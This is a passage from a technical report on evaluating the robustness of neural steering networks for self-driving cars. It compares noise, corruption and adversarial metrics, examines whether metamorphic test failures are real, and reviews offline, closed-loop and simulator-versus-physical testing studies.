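For q = 2, the squares for the first network add up to 92, so their mean is 9.2 and its square root is 3.0. The first network does better on the quantile because the 9° swerve doesn't affect it. The second does better on the tail average over the same 20%, which is (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 for the first. A steering system that is nearly always smooth but occasionally swerves by 9° is presumably worse than one that wobbles by 3°, so the tail average seems the better choice. Which network does better on a pass-or-fail count depends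 on ε. With ε = 2.5° the first network fails on 10% of changes and the second on 60%, but with ε = 5° the first still fails on 10% and the second never fails.

These measures become hard to estimate as they approach the worst case. Rice and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on images whose pixel values could each change by up to 0.03. They estimated M_q at q = 1,000 from 500 random draws per image and got 1.2. (Their e is the classifier's training loss, not an angle.) A sampler that starts with random changes and gradually favours those with higher loss, following the gradient, gave 5.0, and a PGD attack reached 18.1. When the changes were flips, rotations, scalings and crops, 500 random draws gave 3.9, and the largest loss they found was 5.6. Random draws thus reached about 70% of the largest loss found when there were only a handful of parameters to vary, but only 7% when there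 were thousands of pixel values.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a quantile that treats the network as a black box, defined as the smallest bound that the network's mean squared error stays within in 95% of noise draws. They average over the whole data set before taking the quantile. With thousands of frames and separate noise for each, the average hardly varies between draws, so the 95% bound is close to the plain average, which hides a few dangerous frames. For steering, it would be better to take the quantile for each seed first.

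### Whether the two rank networks alike

A tester may only need to know which of several networks is the most robust. If failure rates and adversarial robustness rank the networks in the same order, the tester could use whichever is easier to compute.

For classifiers under pixel changes, failure rates are often unrelated to adversarial robustness. Rice and colleagues compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the loss, so lower is better.

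| Training | Average (q = 1) | q = 10 | q = 100 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 18.14 |
| On random changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.41 |

Of the three networks, the adversarially trained one performs worst on average but by far the best under attack. Its loss is higher to begin with, but barely depends on which small change the input receives.

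Robey and colleagues got even more lopsided results. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to eight grey levels. The table gives their results as shares of CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Right on random changes, on average | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Right under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

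Their own method is the best of these under random changes, even by the strict 99% standard, and the worst under attack. Anyone who chose a network by its failure rate in uniform noise would pick the one that an attacker can make fail on nearly every image. This is consistent with the half-space formula. An error rate well below 1% can still leave the nearest error within a budget of eight levels per value, because the budget allows changes perfectly aligned with the gradient. The formula also implies that halving an already small failure rate moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. For a linear steering network, going from 1% to 0.5% increases the distance d by 9%.

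A network's robustness can vary between corruptions such as fog and blur. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five corruption strengths.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random speckle) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
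| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All in the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training helps with speckle and blur but hurts with fog and contrast. The adversarially trained network has the higher overall average only because the benchmark contains many kinds of noise and blur. On brightness, fog and contrast alone, the ordinary network averages 92% and the adversarially trained one 79%. A driving test is most likely to include those three changes, so the ordinary network would do better on it.

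*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a training term that controls how strongly each unit in an image classifier prefers a single class. Using the term to discourage this preference raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption, but made the network easier to fool with gradient attacks. A steering network has no classes, so the method has no direct equivalent there, but the result is clear evidence that robustness to corruption and robustness to gradient attacks can move in opposite directions.

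Much of the work on steering networks has measured only corruptions. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues tested Nvidia's network on blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in colour and brightness. They scored it by the share of frames on which its steering angle was within a set tolerance of the human driver's, averaged over six tolerances. The network was least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to brightness. Among these corruptions, theory links the failure rate to a pixel distance only for noise, so no such distance can be derived from the network's failure rate under brightness shifts, which harmed it most.

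Their training method picks, for each kind of corruption, the strength that currently does the most damage. "Adversarial" in the title refers to this choice, and the main comparison includes no gradient attack on the pixels. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), which includes DAVE-2 among its systems, reports that most of the corruptions it studies reduce robustness but that the same one can affect different tasks and models quite differently, which a single score for "corruption robustness" would not show.

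In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) did measure both on one steering network. They trained Nvidia's network on Audi's driving data in seven ways and used the same accuracy score as Shen and colleagues. The "unseen" corruptions, which did not appear in training, include fog, snow, frost and motion blur. The last column uses images altered by PGD at the highest strength they tried.

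| Training | Clean images | Unseen corruptions | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.4% | 51.1% |
| AdvBN | 76.6% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| AugMix | 78.0% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| AugMax | 77.2% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | 80.5% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| MaxUp | 78.9% | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| AutoJoin | 84.7% | 80.3% | 81.1% |

The two orders nearly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical orders) and only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Part of the agreement could come from some networks steering better overall, since AutoJoin also leads on clean images. But ranking the methods by how much accuracy they lose relative to clean images still gives a correlation of 0.89. One of the swaps fits the classifier results. AdvBN uses gradients in training, while AugMix only layers random filters, and AdvBN does better on the PGD images but slightly worse on the corruptions.

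This result is less reassuring than it seems for testers who can only run random corruptions, because the last column doesn't measure adversarial robustness in the sense of W. The PGD images were computed by Villarreal and colleagues on a network trained on clean data and then given unchanged to all the others. For those other networks, the images are one more fixed corruption, and the test measures how well an attack transfers rather than how close each network's own nearest failure is. Deng and colleagues found that attacks on steering networks transferred poorly, so a network could do well on such images and still be easy to attack directly.

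The attack may also have been weak. At the highest strength, a single gradient step left the ordinarily trained network with an accuracy of 50.1%, slightly lower than the 51.1% after PGD, although PGD's repeated steps should do at least as much damage. A proper comparison would attack each of the seven networks using its own gradients. The agreement might still hold, but the classifier results give reason to doubt it, because the classifiers that did best on random changes were among the easiest to attack.

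## Whether a reported failure is real and makes the car leave the road

So far, this report has counted every violation of a metamorphic relation as a failure of the network. Some of these violations are not real failures, because the relation may be false for that image or no camera would record such an image. In other cases, the wrong angle may last a single frame and hardly affect where the car goes. Conversely, errors too small to fail any test can add up and take the car off the road.

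### When the correct angle changes too

A shifted or rotated frame can call for a different steering angle, and camera geometry gives the size of the change. Suppose the camera sits at height H above a flat road and has a focal length of F pixels. A point on the road at distance X to the right and Z ahead appears at

u = F·X/Z and v = F·H/Z

where u counts pixels to the right of the image centre and v counts pixels below the horizon.

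If the car turns left by an angle ψ, everything near the middle of the picture moves right by about F·tan ψ, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels, regardless of distance. Shifting the whole frame by k pixels therefore imitates a turn of arctan(k/F). For a frame 640 pixels wide and a camera with a 60° field of view, F is about 554. DeepTest's largest shift, 100 pixels, therefore makes the car appear to point about 10° to the left of its lane.

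To reach a point on the lane centre 15 metres ahead, a car must follow an arc with a radius of 42 metres. With 2.8 metres between its axles, it must turn its front wheels 3.8° to the right. If the correct angle on the original frame was 0°, a test with ε = 3° fails a network that gives the correct 3.8° on the shifted frame and passes one that keeps steering straight ahead. A shift of 10 pixels requires a change of only 0.4°, so the relation causes little error there. For large shifts, a tester could instead require the angle to change by the calculated amount, to within ε.

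A real sideways move shears the image of the road, shifting the nearest points most and leaving the horizon in place. If the car moves left by s, a point on the road moves right in the image by F·s/Z, which equals (s/H)·v, where F is the focal length in pixels, Z is the distance ahead to the point, H is the camera's height and v is the point's distance below the horizon in pixels. With the camera 1.5 metres up, moving half a metre shifts each row of road pixels by a third of its distance below the horizon. Shearing a frame this way simulates moving the car sideways, so the network should steer back.

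Rotating the frame by θ around a point on the horizon tilts a lane centre that ran straight down the picture. If the camera were level, the tilted line would be a lane centre H·tan θ to one side, where H is the camera's height. DeepTest's rotations range from 3° to 30°, which correspond to offsets of 8 and 87 centimetres. A network could also use the tilted horizon as evidence that the camera has rolled and the car has not moved sideways. The unchanged steering angle would then be right, but a car would record a 30° tilt only if it were about to tip over.

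DeepTest reports few false alarms from a visual check of its images, but it is hard to tell from a still frame whether the road calls for a steering angle of 0° or 4°.

### Relations taken from traffic rules

Other relations require a change in a stated direction. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations, for example that the car should slow down if a red light appears at an intersection. Three experts on metamorphic testing agreed with 93% of the German relations and 94% of the Californian ones.

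Some of the relations they rejected hold only in certain situations. A new 50 km/h sign should slow the car only if it is going faster than that. A green light should not make a stationary car "keep its current speed". To avoid such cases, AutoMT chooses recordings that suit each relation.

Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers whether the networks' predicted speed or steering was reasonable in 118 edited clips. AutoMT reported a violation in 44.1% of cases. The drivers agreed in 29.3% of all cases and found the behaviour reasonable in the other 14.8%, so by their standard about a third of the reported violations were false alarms. In one of these, AutoMT had added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe.

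About a third of the passes were also doubtful. In one, the network slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. Agreement among the drivers was only fair (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so their verdicts are also a rough standard.

### Images that no camera would record

AutoMT makes its images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. One model adds new objects to a frame, and another, InstructPix2Pix, edits the whole frame to show rain, snow or a dust storm. A video generator then turns the result into a short clip.

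Liang and colleagues automatically checked whether each clip kept the same type of road, whether its relation made sense, and whether the requested change was visible. Only 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian ones passed all three checks. The main problem was the image editing rather than the language models. The requested change was visible in only about half of AutoMT's clips, and using nine relations written by experts did not consistently raise the pass rates, which were 50% for the German clips and 39% for the Californian ones.

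If the editor fails to draw a pedestrian, the network is right to keep its speed, but doing so violates a relation that requires it to slow down, which adds a false failure to the count. Even among clips that passed the checks, the drivers rated only 64.5% better than neutral for realism. They complained of blurred pictures and of trees that vanished when the editor made room for pedestrians. These rates combine weather changes with added objects, so they do not measure the quality of the generated weather alone.

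*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports a larger human study, on image classifiers. The researchers used five programs to generate images that a classifier got wrong, starting from handwritten fives, house numbers showing a five, and photographs of pizza. Two people looked at each image, and 220 people took part in total. The table gives the share of images that people recognised as belonging to the task, followed by the share of those that still showed the original class.

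| Program and what it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz, pixels (faint noise) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad, inputs of an image generator | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, inner layers of an image generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus, control points of a drawn outline | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

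Pixel changes did better than their reputation suggests. People recognised most of the DeepXplore images, and most of those still showed the original class. 90% of Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a five, so the classifier was often right to change its answer. An image can therefore look natural even when the metamorphic relation no longer holds for it. The equivalent for steering would be a convincing snowy road whose lane bends slightly more than the original, which AutoMT's check on the type of road would miss.

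DeepJanus is the closest of the five to a renderer, because it redraws the digit from a few parameters. This worked very well for handwritten digits but badly for house numbers, which it drew as bare black-and-white outlines. Meaningful parameters therefore do not guarantee valid images if the drawing model does not suit the subject.

Automatic filters only partly solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella tried two that reject images unlike the training data, one of them built for driving. The filters agreed with people's judgments 78% of the time on average, but only 11% and 16% of the time on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. DeepXplore had often turned the black background grey, which barely affects how people read a digit but never occurs in the training set. Such a filter could also reject images of fog or dusk in a driving test if the training data contain neither.

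Rendered driving scenes have a related weakness, because their texture differs from a camera's even though their content may be plausible. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) paired 92 simulated drives with stretches of the Udacity recordings that had similar steering angles. For two contest networks, Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66% of pairs, and in all the others its error was larger on the simulated images. Testing Chauffeur in simulation could therefore easily turn up errors that it makes mainly on rendered roads.

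Riccio and Tonella consider pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such patterns hardly ever occur unless the camera malfunctions. Their rarity is a good reason to leave them out of an estimate of how often a car will fail in ordinary traffic, but it does not protect the car from an attacker, who chooses the image. An attacker still has to get the pattern in front of the camera, though DeepBillboard's printed boards kept part of their effect on a real road.

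### What a wrong angle does to the car

Suppose a car travels at speed v with a distance ℓ between its axles, and its front wheels are off by a small angle e (in radians) for a time t. Its heading changes by v·e·t/ℓ, and it drifts sideways by

v²·e·t²/(2ℓ)

At 30 km/h, with a wheelbase of ℓ = 2.8 metres, a 10° error on one frame of a 20-frame-per-second video turns the car by 1.5°. The true effect is smaller, because real wheels cannot turn 10° and back in a twentieth of a second. The next frame shows the car pointing slightly off its lane, and a competent network steers back.

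A 1° error would pass most of the tests described so far, but if it lasts 2.7 seconds (54 frames) uncorrected, the car drifts 1.6 metres, enough to leave the lane. A constant 1° error turns the car by 8° over that time, while 1° errors that point left or right at random typically turn it by about 1°.

A network that steers back towards the lane centre can stop a constant error from growing into a lane departure. If the network is biased by 1° but also steers back by 5° for every metre off-centre, the car settles 20 centimetres from the centre, where the two effects cancel. How well a network steers back is therefore very important, but recordings of good human driving contain few frames that would test it.

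### Average error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving networks in CARLA and compared their errors on recorded frames with how often they reached a destination in closed loop. They evaluated each network several times during training, with 25 trips each time, and kept the half with the lowest errors. The usual measure, mean squared error on front-camera images, had a correlation of only 0.39 in magnitude with driving success. In a town the networks had not seen in training, two had the same squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

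Codevilla and colleagues found that summing the errors over several frames did not improve the correlation, although it should expose a constant bias. Adding images from two side cameras, which show the road as if the car had turned away from it, raised the correlation to 0.77. The side images test whether a network steers back, so this result fits the idea that recovery matters most.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared single-frame and closed-loop tests on each of 90 scenarios, which they generated in the commercial simulator PreScan with varied roads, weather and traffic. A network failed the single-frame test if its average error over the scenario reached 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

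| Network | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed both | Failed only on frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |

The single-frame test missed 53% of Autumn's closed-loop failures, 79% of Chauffeur's and 70% of Komanda's. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° on every frame and the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off-centre. Of the 76 failures in the single-frame test, 74 also failed in closed loop. But the cars failed in 83% of all closed-loop runs, so most of the 76 would be expected to fail there even if large frame errors were not dangerous.

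The 2.5° threshold probably explains some of the missed failures. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that takes a car one metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That matches a car moving in a straight line at 2.5° to the lane, but a car whose wheels stay turned follows a curve. By the formula above, a steady front-wheel error of about 0.6° would take it just as far in the same time. They report that halving the threshold changed some of the counts but not the conclusion. They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, under which measuring steering error alone would be sufficient, but no rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

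### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and found much closer agreement. They objected that an average over a whole drive hides a few bad seconds, and that the reference angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path and so had seen different images.

One study used a small radio-controlled car called Donkey Car on an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of both. The researchers trained the driving models Autumn and Chauffeur separately for the real and simulated cars, then corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects until the car left the track. For each failure, they kept only the three seconds before it. They matched each frame to the most similar training image and used the human driver's steering angle for that image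 as the reference.

With the same 2.5° threshold, the single-frame test now missed only 2 of 36 failures in the simulator. Averaging over the whole drive, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, missed 20 of the 36. On the physical car, the single-frame test missed 4 of 36 according to the paper's table, though the text mentions only two.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Stocco and colleagues found that the errors are visible on individual frames if the tester knows where to look. They knew where to look because a closed-loop run had already ended in failure, and they examined frames from the network's own drive. A tester with only recordings of a human driver has neither a known failure nor frames from the network's own drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether current tests on recorded data reflect how well a model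 drives on the road.

The replication also measured false alarms. The physical car drove 36 uncorrupted test sequences safely, but the single-frame test reported a failure in nine of them, or 25%. At least three of these false alarms came from differences in driving style between the network and the human driver. In one, the human was correcting the car's course after a bend while the network steered almost straight. In another, the network turned harder than the human on a right-hand bend, and in a third it began to turn left a few frames earlier.

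### From the simulator to a physical car

A closed-loop test in a simulator can also mislead, either by missing failures that occur on the real vehicle (false confidence) or by producing failures that do not (false alarms). Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of those studies reported more than one family of measurements, such as image quality together with driving behaviour.

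Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made one of the few direct measurements for steering networks in *Mind the Gap!*, an earlier experiment with Donkey Car. They ran 642 laps with DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, half in the simulator and half on the physical track. In each lap, they added either a corruption or an adversarial pattern to the camera images. Some adversarial patterns were active for the whole lap and others only near a curve. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, how early it left, and whether it got back.

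| | Same severity | Worse in the simulator | Worse on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 settings with corruptions | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 36 settings with adversarial patterns | 56% | 44% | 0% |

For corruptions, the bigger risk was missing a real failure in the simulator. Of 86 settings in which the car completed a simulated lap without a failure, 25 (29%) led to a failure on the physical track. Adversarial patterns were more dangerous in the simulator for Chauffeur, which failed in 8 of 12 attacked laps there but in none on the physical track. DAVE-2 failed in all 12 in both. Stocco and colleagues suggest that natural variation in real camera images disrupts the patterns.

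The physical car also corrected itself less often after a corruption made it leave the track. It got back and finished the lap in 7% of cases, compared with 23% for the simulated car. In ordinary laps without corruption, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the car's position on the track differed, and comparing only the angles would have missed this difference.

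These figures come from a 1:16-scale car moving at 5 km/h or less on one indoor track with no traffic, so they are weak evidence about full-size cars. The simulated and physical cars also used separately trained copies of each network, which may explain some of the disagreement. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises earlier work with small robots for documenting the gap without isolating its causes. Results can also differ between simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeats a test of a pedestrian-detection system in a second commercial simulator, and Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement between the two sets of results as low.

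A tester who can run only some physical tests can use the simulator to choose them. Stocco and colleagues ran each network many times on the same image with random neurons switched off, and used the spread of the resulting steering angles to measure its uncertainty. In the simulator, 86 settings produced no failure. Repeating only the settings with above-average uncertainty on the physical track would have cut the number of physical tests by about half and caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures.
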